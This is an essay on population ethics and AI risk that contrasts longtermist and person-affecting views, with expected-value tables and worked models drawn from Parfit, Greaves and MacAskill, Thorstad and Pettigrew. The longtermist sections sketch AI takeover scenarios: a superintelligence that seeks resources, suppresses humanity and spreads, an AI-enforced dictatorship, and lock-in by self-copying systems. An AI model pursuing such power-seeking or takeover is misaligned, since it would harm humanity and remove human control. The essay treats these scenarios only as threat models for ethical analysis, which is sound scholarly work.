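# AI Risk and Whose Lives Count: Longtermist and Person-Affecting Priorities

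## What the two schools disagree about

People want to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for different reasons. Longtermists point to the value of the long-run future, which an AI catastrophe could destroy or spoil. Others count only, or mainly, the interests of people who are alive now or who will exist whatever anyone decides. Both groups can support the same safety work, but they may rank the dangers differently, and they can reach opposite conclusions about how fast to build more powerful systems. The dispute predates concern about AI and comes from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people there will be and who they will be.

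In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. "Long-term" here means thousands or even millions of years, whereas most appeals to think ahead about climate change or poverty concern the coming decades, or perhaps the next century.

If an AI system killed everyone on Earth, about eight billion people would die and no later generations would exist. The two schools disagree about which of these losses is the reason to prevent it.

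*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) describes the same two losses, the deaths and the missing future generations, for extinction in general, with an asteroid as its first example. If things go smoothly, there might be ten thousand trillion (10¹⁶) future people or vastly more, so anyone who judges by total welfare may well conclude that the missing generations matter far more than the deaths. Many people, however, accept duties to improve the lives of present and future people but no similar duty to increase the number of future people. If they are right, extinction is terrible because of the deaths, and the empty future, which contains nobody who could complain about it, makes it little or no worse.

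The longtermist school ranks AI risks mainly by their effect on the value of the long-run future, including the lives of possible future people. The person-affecting school ranks them by their effects on people who are alive now or will exist whatever we choose. Both schools agree that eight billion deaths would be a grave loss, but they disagree about how much worse extinction would be because later generations would never exist. The number of possible future people is so large that this further loss can outweigh every other consideration, if it counts at all.

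### The basic terms

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. Curing someone's chronic pain, for example, raises their welfare. A life is worth living if it contains more good than bad for the person living it. Both schools usually assume that most lives contain much more good than bad. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a child whose life is clearly not worth living. This Wretched Child lives for only a few years, in pain that nobody can wholly relieve.

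On the total view, the outcome with the greater sum of welfare is better, so adding a good life makes the world better. Ten people at a welfare level of 5 have a total of 50, while twenty people at level 3 have a total of 60. The world with twenty people is therefore better, although each person in it has less welfare than each of the ten. Parfit compared this to the way two bottles that are each more than half full hold more than one full bottle.

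On a person-affecting view, how much a person's welfare matters morally depends on whether that person exists now or will exist whatever is chosen. If a couple decides not to have a child who would have been happy, no child has missed out, and the decision was not worse for anyone (leaving aside the couple themselves and other people). In his 1976 essay *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit contrasted this view with an impersonal one by giving two versions of a utilitarian principle. The impersonal version is "We ought to increase happiness." The person-affecting version is "It is better to do what affects people for the better." The two give the same advice for most everyday choices but differ when the choice determines who will exist.

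Both schools need to sort people by how their existence depends on the decision. When a government decides whether to license a dangerous AI system, everyone alive at that moment is a present person. A baby whose parents will conceive her next week whichever option the government chooses is not yet a present person, but she is a necessary one. A child born in 2070 only because the government refused the licence and humanity survived is a contingent person, meaning that he exists under some of the options but not others.

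There are fewer necessary people the further ahead one looks. Large policies change who meets whom and when they conceive, and therefore who comes into existence. Parfit compared two rates of population growth and concluded that, after three centuries, no one would exist in both outcomes. This produces the non-identity problem, in which a policy that changes who comes into existence seems to harm none of the people it brings about, provided their lives are worth living. In practice, someone who counts only necessary people will be thinking mostly about people alive today and some of their children.

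The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A measure that cuts the chance of eight billion deaths by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Both schools use this sort of sum, but they include different people in it.

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Extinction is the obvious example, and the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry also lists permanent global totalitarianism. Philosophers have not settled the exact definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether to define it by a loss of expected value or by a loss of potential. The choice matters if the future was already unlikely to go well, because destroying it would then lose a great deal of potential but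 much less expected value.

### The AI outcomes to compare

"AI catastrophe" covers several different events, and a person can have strong reasons to fear one and weak reasons to fear another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a set of possible endpoints and distinguishes the loss of biological survival, the capacity of civilisation and meaningful human agency. A death toll doesn't measure all of these losses, because humanity could survive in full numbers but have no further say in what happens to it.

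The table adds two outcomes in which humans may keep control, and it separates each outcome's effects on present people from its effects on future people.

| Outcome | People alive at the time | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | All die | None exist |
| AI takeover with survivors | Some may die; the rest lose control of their affairs | They exist, perhaps in small numbers, on terms that AI systems set |
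| Lock-in of a bad regime | They live under it, perhaps until they die | They live under it for as long as it lasts |
| A future with many suffering minds | Perhaps no effect at all | Very many lives that are worse than nothing, whether human, animal or digital |
| Harms already occurring, such as fraud or discrimination | Some people bear them now | Little effect, unless the harm persists |

Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time. A bad lock-in and a future full of suffering minds are both trajectory changes for the worse, in which civilisation survives but the future is lastingly less good than it could have been. If the change is permanent and destroys most of the future's value, it is also an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies.

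*Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes separating these non-extinction losses from extinction itself, because most ethical and empirical views would prioritize preventing extinction. This seems right about ethical views, since extinction kills everyone whom the person-affecting school counts. The claim about empirical views is too hasty, because someone who puts the chance of extinction near zero will not make it a priority, whatever their ethics.

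### Who counts, when, and how certain

That reply raises a question of fact, and arguments about AI risk often confuse such questions with the ethical one. It helps to ask separately whose interests count, when the harm would occur, and how likely it is. Whose interests count is an ethical question that no test of an AI system will settle. Timing and likelihood are questions of fact, though hard ones, and two people with the same moral views can disagree widely about them.

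A person can reject longtermism and still be very afraid of extinction. If someone gives no weight to people who do not yet exist, but thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everybody within ten years, the expected toll by that estimate is 400 million people alive today. One can dispute the 5%, but the ethics behind the calculation is very ordinary. The fear can also be personal and require no view about unborn people. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, writes about his prospects of reaching 65 before an AI apocalypse kills him.

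Conversely, a convinced longtermist may believe that dangerous AI is very far off, or that the arguments for AI risk are weak, and work on preventing pandemics instead.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the reasoning of speakers on both sides of the AI risk debate into chains of argument. Five speakers argued that other catastrophic threats outweigh the existential risk from AI, because takeover scenarios are more speculative, distant or physically constrained. Two held that putting a probability on AI doom is invalid speculation. Two argued that if the danger is centuries away, present efforts are unlikely to affect it and future people will be better placed to act. These small counts are weak evidence of how common each opinion is. But a longtermist could make any of these arguments, because none requires denying that future people matter.

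People also confuse effects on people alive today with effects that come soon. A programme that improves the care of babies born in 2035 would bring benefits within a decade, but none of those babies is alive today, so a view that counts only present people gives their welfare no weight. Conversely, a child who is ten today could suffer for another seventy years under a bad regime that locks itself in next year. The same view counts all of that harm, because the child is already alive.

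*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains why doubts about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe matter for longtermism. Many longtermists name AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. If the arguments for that claim fail, longtermism loses part of its practical case, and poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. The same doubts also weaken the person-affecting case for working to prevent extinction from AI, probably by more. A longtermist can answer that even a tiny probability deserves attention when the future is so large, but someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today multiplies that probability by a much smaller number of lives.

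### Where the dispute comes from

The modern argument began as a defence of utilitarianism, the theory that judges acts by their effects on happiness. A common objection was that utilitarians must want as many children as possible, so long as the children would be more happy than miserable. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that the theory, as Bentham and Mill understood it, requires us to make people as happy as possible if they exist, but gives us no duty to produce them. He imagined a king who promises the people of Fervia that he will greatly increase Fervian happiness, and does so by annexing a city of blissful Martians. The average rises, but none of the original Fervians is any happier. Narveson thought the birth of a happy child raises general happiness in the same way, without making anyone happier than they were before. He also argued that we have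 a duty not to have a child who would be miserable, and the two claims together are now known as the procreation asymmetry. Decades later, he summarized his view as a commitment to making people happy, but not to making happy people. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, is among those who think the asymmetry is indefensible. He holds that we have about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

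Parfit's 1984 book set out most of the problems that the two schools still argue over. Near its end he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. But he found it very hard to accept one implication of the total view, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. He wanted a theory that avoided this implication and also solved the non-identity problem, and he admitted that he had not found one.

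In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to technology and concluded that standard utilitarians should put reducing existential risk above everything else, including faster progress. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) became a standard reference for longtermists who want to prevent the loss of future generations.

The two schools are patterns of argument, not organisations, and many people hold parts of both. Someone can share Parfit's judgement about the last 1% without accepting the total view. He pointed out that people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness might agree with him, because extinction would cut off the highest achievements in science, art and justice. Some people who deny any duty to create happy people also care about the far future. Thomas expects very many views to support efforts to reduce the number and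 severity of bad future lives.

Bostrom has argued from both positions. *Astronomical Waste* included the argument that, if only existing people count, they would have to balance safety against speed, since they must live long enough to enjoy what the technology brings. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returns to that stance at length. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, and his models suggest that, for the sake of people now alive, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In a note at the top of the online version, he warns that any judgement about which timeline is best all things considered must also weigh other important factors. In the paper's LessWrong discussion, a reply that is apparently also his says that the writer would not argue that the person-affecting stance is the correct one, but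 thinks it may be one component of a more plausible and more complex view.

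## The longtermist argument: AI risk as the loss of a long future

Longtermists who want to reduce AI risk usually reason in five steps:

1. The future could contain vastly more lives than the present does.
2. Welfare counts equally whenever it occurs.
3. Adding good lives makes the world better.
4. AI policy can predictably change the odds of a long and good future.
5. The long-run effects of AI policy therefore outweigh its effects on the next few decades.

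Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the general form of this argument in *The case for strong longtermism*. Strong longtermism is the thesis that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future, which might begin a hundred years from now. They apply the thesis to the biggest decisions, such as how a society spends money that could go to any cause. In those decisions, they claim that every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The good available now could still be large, since they claim only that some uses of the money do many times more.

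### How large the numbers are

Suppose, as Thomas does, that 10¹⁶ people could live after us. A policy that raised the chance that they will live by one in a million would add ten billion (10¹⁰) lives in expectation. That is more than the number of people now alive, and far more than the 8,000 present people whom the same change in probability would save in expectation.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number of future lives from how long civilisation might last and how many people might live in each century. Ten billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries, a typical span for a mammal species, gives 10¹⁴. A civilisation that spread through the Solar System could reach 10²⁷, and one that filled the Milky Way could reach 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if digital minds can be conscious. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) also arrives at an expected 10¹⁴ lives,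 by assuming ten billion people in each century and a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years for which Earth should stay habitable.

The largest scenarios dominate any average of this kind. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number, whereas a 0.01% chance that humans fill the galaxy adds 10³² to it. Readers may well distrust a conclusion that depends on a tiny chance of a huge number. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this worry, and repeat their calculations with three figures: a main estimate of 10²⁴, a low estimate of 10¹⁸, and 10¹⁴, which excludes both space settlement and digital minds.

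The table shows their estimates of how many lives each $100 would add or save in expectation. For comparison, $100 spent on antimalarial bednets saves about 0.025 lives in the near term.

| Use of $100 | If 10¹⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
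| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Only AI work beats bednets in every column, but its figures have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They say that no hard quantitative evidence exists here and that the 1% is a judgement. The conclusion can still hold if the 1% is far too high. With 10¹⁴ future lives, bednets would win only if $1 billion prevented fewer than one in 400,000 such catastrophes.

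A mistake about whether safety research helps or harms would do more damage. If the research also speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems, its net effect could be negative, and the harm would be vast if the future at stake is vast. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Their view is plausible for the field as a whole, though not for every project in it. Their estimate also applies to a small field, in which the only major foundation with this focus was spending under $30 million a year. Each additional dollar should do less as total spending grows.

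The premise about time attracts less attention, but the argument fails without it. Greaves and colleagues imagine a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years. It seems clear that one should save the two. If we discounted welfare by 1% a year merely because it comes later, an endless future with today's population would be worth only about as much as one more century of present welfare.

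Whether anyone can steer the far future is a question of fact. The effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows about a putting green. The ball keeps moving, but if it drops into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is a lasting state of this kind, and so is rule by an AI system that can copy itself indefinitely. An action that changes which lasting state the world ends up in therefore has lasting effects.

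We might still pick the wrong action. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science. They answer that it is reasonable to act on the best guess from present evidence, and that a society unsure what to do can fund research or save its money for later. This shows that acting under such ignorance can be rational, but not that our guesses are better than the medieval ones.

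Even if long-term work does the most good, it may not be a duty. Greaves and colleagues say that you need not ruin your clothes to fetch a child's football from a pond, but you must wade in if the child is drowning, because then the stakes are high and you sacrifice little. They think long-term work is like the drowning case.

### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* ranks safety above speed in developing technology, even though delay is an extremely large loss on the total view. Very advanced technology could sustain an enormous population of happy people across the accessible universe, so each year of delay loses the good lives that people would have lived in that year.

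A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a flourishing civilisation would last a billion years and be equally valuable in each of them. Starting ten years late loses one part in 100 million of that value, whereas never starting loses all of it. A ten-year delay is therefore worth accepting if it raises the chance of success by more than one in 100 million. (Longtermists now often use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss of the future itself, and not for the cost of delay.)

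For AI, this means that slower development can be worth a great deal of lost progress even if it makes the transition only slightly safer. But if a pause let a more reckless developer take the lead, or left humanity exposed for longer to engineered pandemics, it could lower the chance of success, and the same reasoning would then count heavily against it. The calculation is also impersonal, in that it gives no special weight to people who would die during the delay. Bostrom's later models for people now alive produce quite different results.

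### Why AI is not like an asteroid

Unlike an asteroid, an AI system that killed everyone would still exist afterwards and might spread. Greaves and MacAskill describe the standard scenario, in which a superintelligence seeks resources and protects itself, eliminates or permanently suppresses humanity, and settles other star systems. Almost any goal, from building grand temples to making paperclips, is easier to achieve with more matter, more energy and a larger workforce. That workforce might consist almost entirely of AI systems, and Greaves and MacAskill think such systems could well have lives that are good or bad for them.

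On the total view, then, how much value a takeover destroys depends on the successors. If they feel nothing, they add no welfare however far they spread, and the long-run loss is the same as the asteroid's. If they are conscious and live well, much of the value survives, although eight billion people may have died in the takeover. If they suffer, or keep other beings who suffer, the takeover is worse than the asteroid. Their goals matter too, because those goals will determine how they use everything within reach. For people who also see value in knowledge, art or justice, the loss depends partly on whether the successors care about any of these.

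Humans could also create a bad future without losing control to a machine. In what Greaves and MacAskill call an entrenchment scenario, an authoritarian state builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellions, an AI army prevents coups, and before he dies the leader passes power to an AI successor that shares his goals. Very large numbers of human followers might then exist for as long as civilisation lasts.

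These scenarios matter for readers who reject the total view. Only one of the four premises, that adding good lives makes the world better, depends on something like that view. The size of the future and our power to influence it are questions of fact, and someone can count all welfare equally across time without wanting more people. If adding a good life is no benefit, as defenders of one half of the procreation asymmetry hold, most of the long-run case for preventing extinction fails. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the case for shaping AI still holds in these scenarios, because a large population will exist either way and we are affecting how good its lives are. Their argument needs only the weaker premise that it is better if those who live later have better lives.

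This works well for the entrenchment scenario but less well for a takeover by systems that feel nothing. There the choice is between a populated future and an empty one, so the argument depends on the total view again. Some strict person-affecting views also do not allow comparisons between outcomes that contain different people, and Greaves and MacAskill call those views implausible for that reason.

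### Futures between worthless and best

If AI can make the future better or worse without causing human extinction, longtermists have reason to work on more than survival. Bostrom once proposed a rule of thumb, called Maxipok, for pursuing the impartial good: maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this is bad advice even for longtermists.

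Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, measured from a zero point at catastrophe. An action that moves P₀ to P₁ and K₀ to K₁ gains

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The term before the plus sign is the gain from likelier survival, and the term after it is the gain from trajectory change. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%, and the future would then be worth 50 on a scale where 100 is the best we could achieve. Raising the chance to 81% adds 0.5 to the expected value, while raising the future's worth to 51 adds 0.8. This comparison doesn't account for which change is easier to bring about.

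Reducing extinction risk can also conflict with making the future better. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines that small terrorist groups have weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently make society more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of the future by 5% at every later time. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, even though it reduces the future's expected value from 99% to 95% of what it would be with certain survival and no such government.

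The rule would be sound if nearly every possible future were either near-worthless or near-best, since no future in between would then be worth aiming for. Bostrom suggested one reason to believe this, which is that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the optimal one. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid hearing the arguments that would change his mind.

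Perhaps, instead, goodness has a ceiling that any free and happy society would almost reach. But misery seems to have no matching floor, so bad futures could still differ enormously. Or perhaps the best use of resources is a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so most futures would be worth close to zero by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on this, but notes that rival groups may divide space between them. If those who would use space best held 30% of it, the future would be worth at least 30% of its maximum, provided the other groups did nothing terrible with their share.

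A trajectory change must also last. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the chance of lock-in this century at least as high as the chance of extinction. AI systems can store exact copies of themselves and check later versions against the originals, so a regime could use them to enforce a constitution indefinitely. Durability is the least secure part of the case, because no institution in 5,000 years of recorded history has come close to lasting for millions of years. But anyone who doubts that good institutions could last that long should also doubt that bad ones could, and so should worry less about permanent AI dictatorship.

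### If the danger never passes

The calculations so far assume that getting through the AI transition secures the whole long future, but it does not if every later century brings new dangers. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a model from the philosopher Toby Ord to show how much this matters.

Let each century of human existence be worth v, and let each carry the same risk r of extinction, after which there is no further value. Humanity completes this century with probability 1 − r, the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

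v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1% per century.

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through is worth this century plus everything expected after it, or v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The policy therefore gains

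fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, but survival is worth only five centuries of value in expectation. Halving a 2% risk adds one percentage point, but survival is worth fifty centuries. Both policies gain half a century of value. Even eliminating this century's risk gains no more than v. Extreme pessimism about extinction therefore adds nothing to the value of cutting the risk by a given proportion, although it looks like the best reason to work against extinction.

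One century still matters a great deal. Suppose it contains ten billion lives, and AI causes all of a constant 0.1% risk. The $1 billion in Greaves and MacAskill's example, which prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, then gains 1% of a century, or 100 million lives. That is ten lives per $100, 400 times the bednet figure. If AI instead contributes the same 0.1% to a total risk of 20%, the gain falls to 0.05 lives per $100, only twice the bednet figure. Without the astronomical numbers, AI safety has to be compared with other good causes on cost and results.

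The case for reducing the risk is stronger if later centuries are worth more than this one, but mainly for people who already think the risk is low. Thorstad considers a future in which the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now. Cutting this century's risk by 10% then gains 4.5 times the value of the present century if the background risk is 20% per century, and 49,950 times if it is 0.2%.

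Many longtermists reply that the danger will pass. On this "time of perils" view, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity gained the power to destroy itself before it learned to control that power, and will be much safer once it has learned. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, in multiples of v, if the risk is 20% per century while the danger lasts.

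| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value of reducing the risk is large only if the dangerous period is short and the period after it is very safe. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has that chance on every day of a year. The first should do almost anything to get through the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

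He doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to be short. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but give little detail on how that would cut the risk so far and so fast. Economists have argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, but in their model the risk comes from consumption, whereas the worst dangers come from new technology. Colonies on other planets would protect us against asteroids, but would do little to protect us against a superintelligence that had already taken control of Earth.

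Thorstad sets aside the reason most relevant to AI, which is that a superintelligence might itself end the dangerous period by managing every other risk. If so, a successful AI transition could be worth far more than fv. But a system able to hold risk near zero for millions of years would also have locked in much else, so this reply depends on whether what it locked in is good.

A longtermist can also assign probabilities to several models instead of choosing one. Suppose the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million per century. The same 10% cut is then worth about 16,000 centuries, and someone who gives this scenario only a 1% chance of being true still expects 160 centuries from it. The arithmetic is hard to fault, but the argument again depends on small chances of enormous futures. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their case may need a controversial assumption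 about how to treat very small probabilities.

### If the future might be bad

On the total view, a long future is worth protecting only if its lives are good on balance, and nobody knows whether they will be. Humans now keep animals in miserable conditions on factory farms, and might one day treat digital minds no better. If we expect more misery than happiness, the total view gives us a reason not to prolong civilisation, and that reason is stronger the larger the future would be.

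Some views about value make it hard to avoid the conclusion that survival is bad in expectation. *Beyond Existential Risk* assumes, for the sake of argument, that no future can be much better than a free and happy society on Earth, while misery can grow without limit. About 10²² star systems are within reach. Using all of them to produce suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good, so a chance of this above one in 10²² would make survival bad in expectation. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this as a problem for the assumption that goodness has an upper limit.

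Greaves and MacAskill respond to the worry that the future may be bad overall by pointing to scenarios in which AI locks in the character of a long-lasting civilisation. In these scenarios the civilisation exists whatever we do, so improving it is worthwhile whether its value would otherwise be positive or negative. This response doesn't cover the case for preventing extinction, which still depends on the future being good overall.

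*Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) argues that even a tiny chance of a terrible future can be enough to defeat the longtermist argument. Pettigrew imagines a charity, the Happy Future Fund, that works to secure a long and happy future but might make the future long without making it happy. The small probability in his example, ε, is one in ten billion.

| Future | Value | Probability now | Change due to the fund |
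|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3ε |
| Middling | 10¹³ | Nearly all the rest | +2ε |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6ε |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +ε |

The fund is a good cause by expected value, since it raises the chance of long happiness three times as much as the chance of long misery. Pettigrew prefers Lara Buchak's decision theory, which lets people give extra weight to worse outcomes. His version takes the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome and raises it to a power n. With n = 1 this is ordinary expected value, and any higher n is risk-averse. Someone with an n of about 1.5 would rather see 35 new species of bird for certain than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

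At n = 1.5, a one-in-a-million chance of the best future counts as if it were one in a billion. The extra chance of misery then outweighs the extra chance of happiness by a factor of more than 300. A person with this value of n should prefer doing nothing to supporting the fund, and should prefer supporting a charity that works for a painless end to humanity to both.

Greaves and MacAskill had claimed that risk aversion strengthens longtermism. They and Pettigrew disagree about which outcome to be cautious about. If extinction is the worst outcome, caution favours preventing it, but if endless misery is worse, caution can favour bringing extinction about. Pettigrew's result also depends on his guess that the long happy future has a one-in-a-million chance, and he calls his probabilities very speculative. With n kept at 1.5, the Happy Future Fund becomes the best of the three options once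 that probability reaches about 36%.

Pettigrew extends the argument to people who do not mind risk. If some members of a roped climbing party would rather turn back, their leader should turn back even if most would go on. Similarly, he thinks anyone who acts for future people should lean towards the attitudes of the risk-averse among them. In the published version of the paper, *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, he still holds that morality requires a risk-averse rule.

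Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case more simply by saying that the leader should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. They add that our choices affect which people will exist and how they will feel about risk. Suppose you could have a cautious child now, with an uncertain life ahead, or a bold child later, whose life would certainly be satisfactory. The cautious child's standards would favour waiting, and the bold child's would favour taking the gamble, so a rule that judges your choice by the standards of the child you have can't guide you, because it condemns both options.

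In their most practical objection, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh grant that we should be risk-averse. Hastening extinction would probably require force, because people will not all agree to stop having children, and a violent attempt could make a long miserable future more likely. They recommend working directly against the things that would make the future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism and factory farming. This work would include preventing a dictator from using AI to make his rule permanent. If two actions reduce the chance of long misery equally, the one that makes happy or middling futures more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever our attitude to risk.

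## Person-affecting views: whose interests count

Longtermist calculations treat a year of good life as equally valuable no matter who lives it. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* illustrates this with a choice about where to give $4,500. The Against Malaria Foundation would use it to save a child, adding about 70 years of good life. The Nuclear Threat Initiative would use it to raise the chance that humanity survives this century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If 10¹⁷ people would live after us, that increase adds 700 years of good life in expectation, ten times as much as the malaria donation.

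Many people would still save the child, and the most natural reason is that the child exists. Nearly all of the 700 years would go to people who need never exist. Two claims often lie behind this reason:

1. One outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone.
2. Existing can't be better for a person than never existing.

The usual argument for the second claim is that if existing were better for you than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for you. But it is hard to see how anything could be worse for someone who doesn't exist. Together, the claims imply that adding happy people without affecting anyone else does not make the world better.

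Person-affecting views also protect present people from extreme demands. Thornley imagines that all eight billion of us could reduce our lives from wonderful to barely worth living to raise the chance of a future containing 10¹⁷ wonderful lives. On the total view, we would have to do this even if the chance rose by only about one in ten million, because that increase is worth ten billion wonderful lives in expectation. (Thornley puts the threshold at eight in ten million, apparently by mistake, since eight billion divided by 10¹⁷ is eight in a hundred million.) "Hard" person-affecting views forbid the sacrifice because it harms people who exist either way, while "soft" views may permit it but never require it.

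A hard view looks much less plausible when the sacrifice is trivial. Suppose you could ensure that all later generations exist by accepting a scratched finger, and nobody alive would otherwise gain or lose. On a hard view, it would be wrong to accept the scratch.

### One AI policy under four views

Suppose a government must decide whether to require a safeguard that lets people correct the AI systems running public services. The safeguard makes those services more expensive at first. Without it, the services steadily deteriorate, and people born after 2060 have worse lives, though still worth living. Like any large policy, the decision also changes who is born after 2060. In the table, each person stands for a group of the same size, and the numbers measure lifetime welfare.

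| Person | Safeguard | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, alive now | 80 | 85 |
| Ben, born next year either way | 80 | 70 |
| Cara, born in 2061 only with the safeguard | 90 | Never exists |
| Dev, born in 2061 only without it | Never exists | 50 |

The total view favours the safeguard by 250 to 205. Person-affecting views give several different answers.

| View | Whose welfare counts | Verdict |
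|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People alive now: Ada | No safeguard, by 85 to 80 |
| Necessitarianism | People who exist on every option: Ada and Ben | Safeguard, by 160 to 155 |
| Actualism | People who do or will in fact exist: Ada, Ben, and either Cara or Dev | Depends on what the government chooses |
| Harm minimisation | Anyone who exists and has less welfare than they could have had | Safeguard, which causes 5 units of harm instead of 10 |

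Harm minimisation is a view based on complaints. Ada can complain that the safeguard costs her 5, and Ben can complain that its absence costs him 10. Dev has no complaint about his 50, because he could not have had more. Nor does Cara have one if she never exists, because on this view nobody can be harmed in an outcome that doesn't contain them. (Most such views would let Dev complain if his life were worse than nothing, which is one half of the procreation asymmetry.)

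The answer also depends on whether we add complaints together. If there were sixty people in Ada's position for every one in Ben's, the safeguard would cause 300 units of harm for every 10 it prevented, so minimising total harm would mean rejecting it. But Ben's complaint would still be the largest any one person had, so a theory that compares complaints individually would favour the safeguard.

Presentism's exclusion of Ben before he is born is hard to defend. Suppose a hospital installs software in its newborn ward that will work properly for five years and then start giving fatal doses. Every child it kills will be born after the installation. Under presentism, the parents' grief counts but the children's deaths do not, although the deaths are predictable and will be just as bad for those children as they would be for children alive today. A presentist might reply that we have duties only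 to people with whom we already share a life or a society. This could explain why we owe more to our own children than to strangers, but it does not justify leaving a trap for strangers who will soon arrive. Presentism's verdict on the AI policy also changes when Ben is born, because his interests then count and the safeguard is favoured by 160 to 155.

Necessitarianism counts Ben from the start. It still leaves out almost everyone in the far future, because their existence depends on what we do.

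Actualism counts future people even if they would not exist under every option, but the option it favours can depend on which one is chosen. Suppose the government requires the safeguard, so that Cara will exist and Dev will not. If we score non-existence as zero, the safeguard wins by 250 to 155. If the government instead rejects the safeguard, Dev will exist and Cara will not, and rejection wins by 205 to 160. Whichever option the government chooses turns out to be right, so actualism does not help a minister decide between them.

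Actualism has the reverse problem with miserable lives. If a couple has a child whose life is terrible, they acted wrongly, because the child is real. But if they don't have the child, it seems that having it would have been permissible, because no real person would have suffered. An actualist can repair this by permitting an option only if it would still be permissible once chosen. That rules out creating the miserable child. In the AI case, however, this rule permits both options, so it gives the government no reason to prefer a future at 90 to one at 50.

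### The non-identity problem

To see this difficulty on its own, suppose that the safeguard costs nothing and has no effect on anyone born before 2060. The only difference is whether Cara lives at 90 or Dev lives at 50. Most people would say that the government should obviously require the safeguard, but there is an argument that it need not:

1. One outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone.
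2. Leaving out the safeguard is not worse for Dev, who has a good life and would otherwise never have existed.
3. It is not worse for Cara, who never exists.
4. It affects nobody else.
5. So leaving out the safeguard is not worse.

An impersonal view, such as the total view, rejects the first premise. Someone could instead deny the second claim behind person-affecting views and say that existing can be better for a person than not existing. Cara would then gain more from existing than Dev does. But creating happy people would also benefit them, which is most of what person-affecting views were meant to avoid saying.

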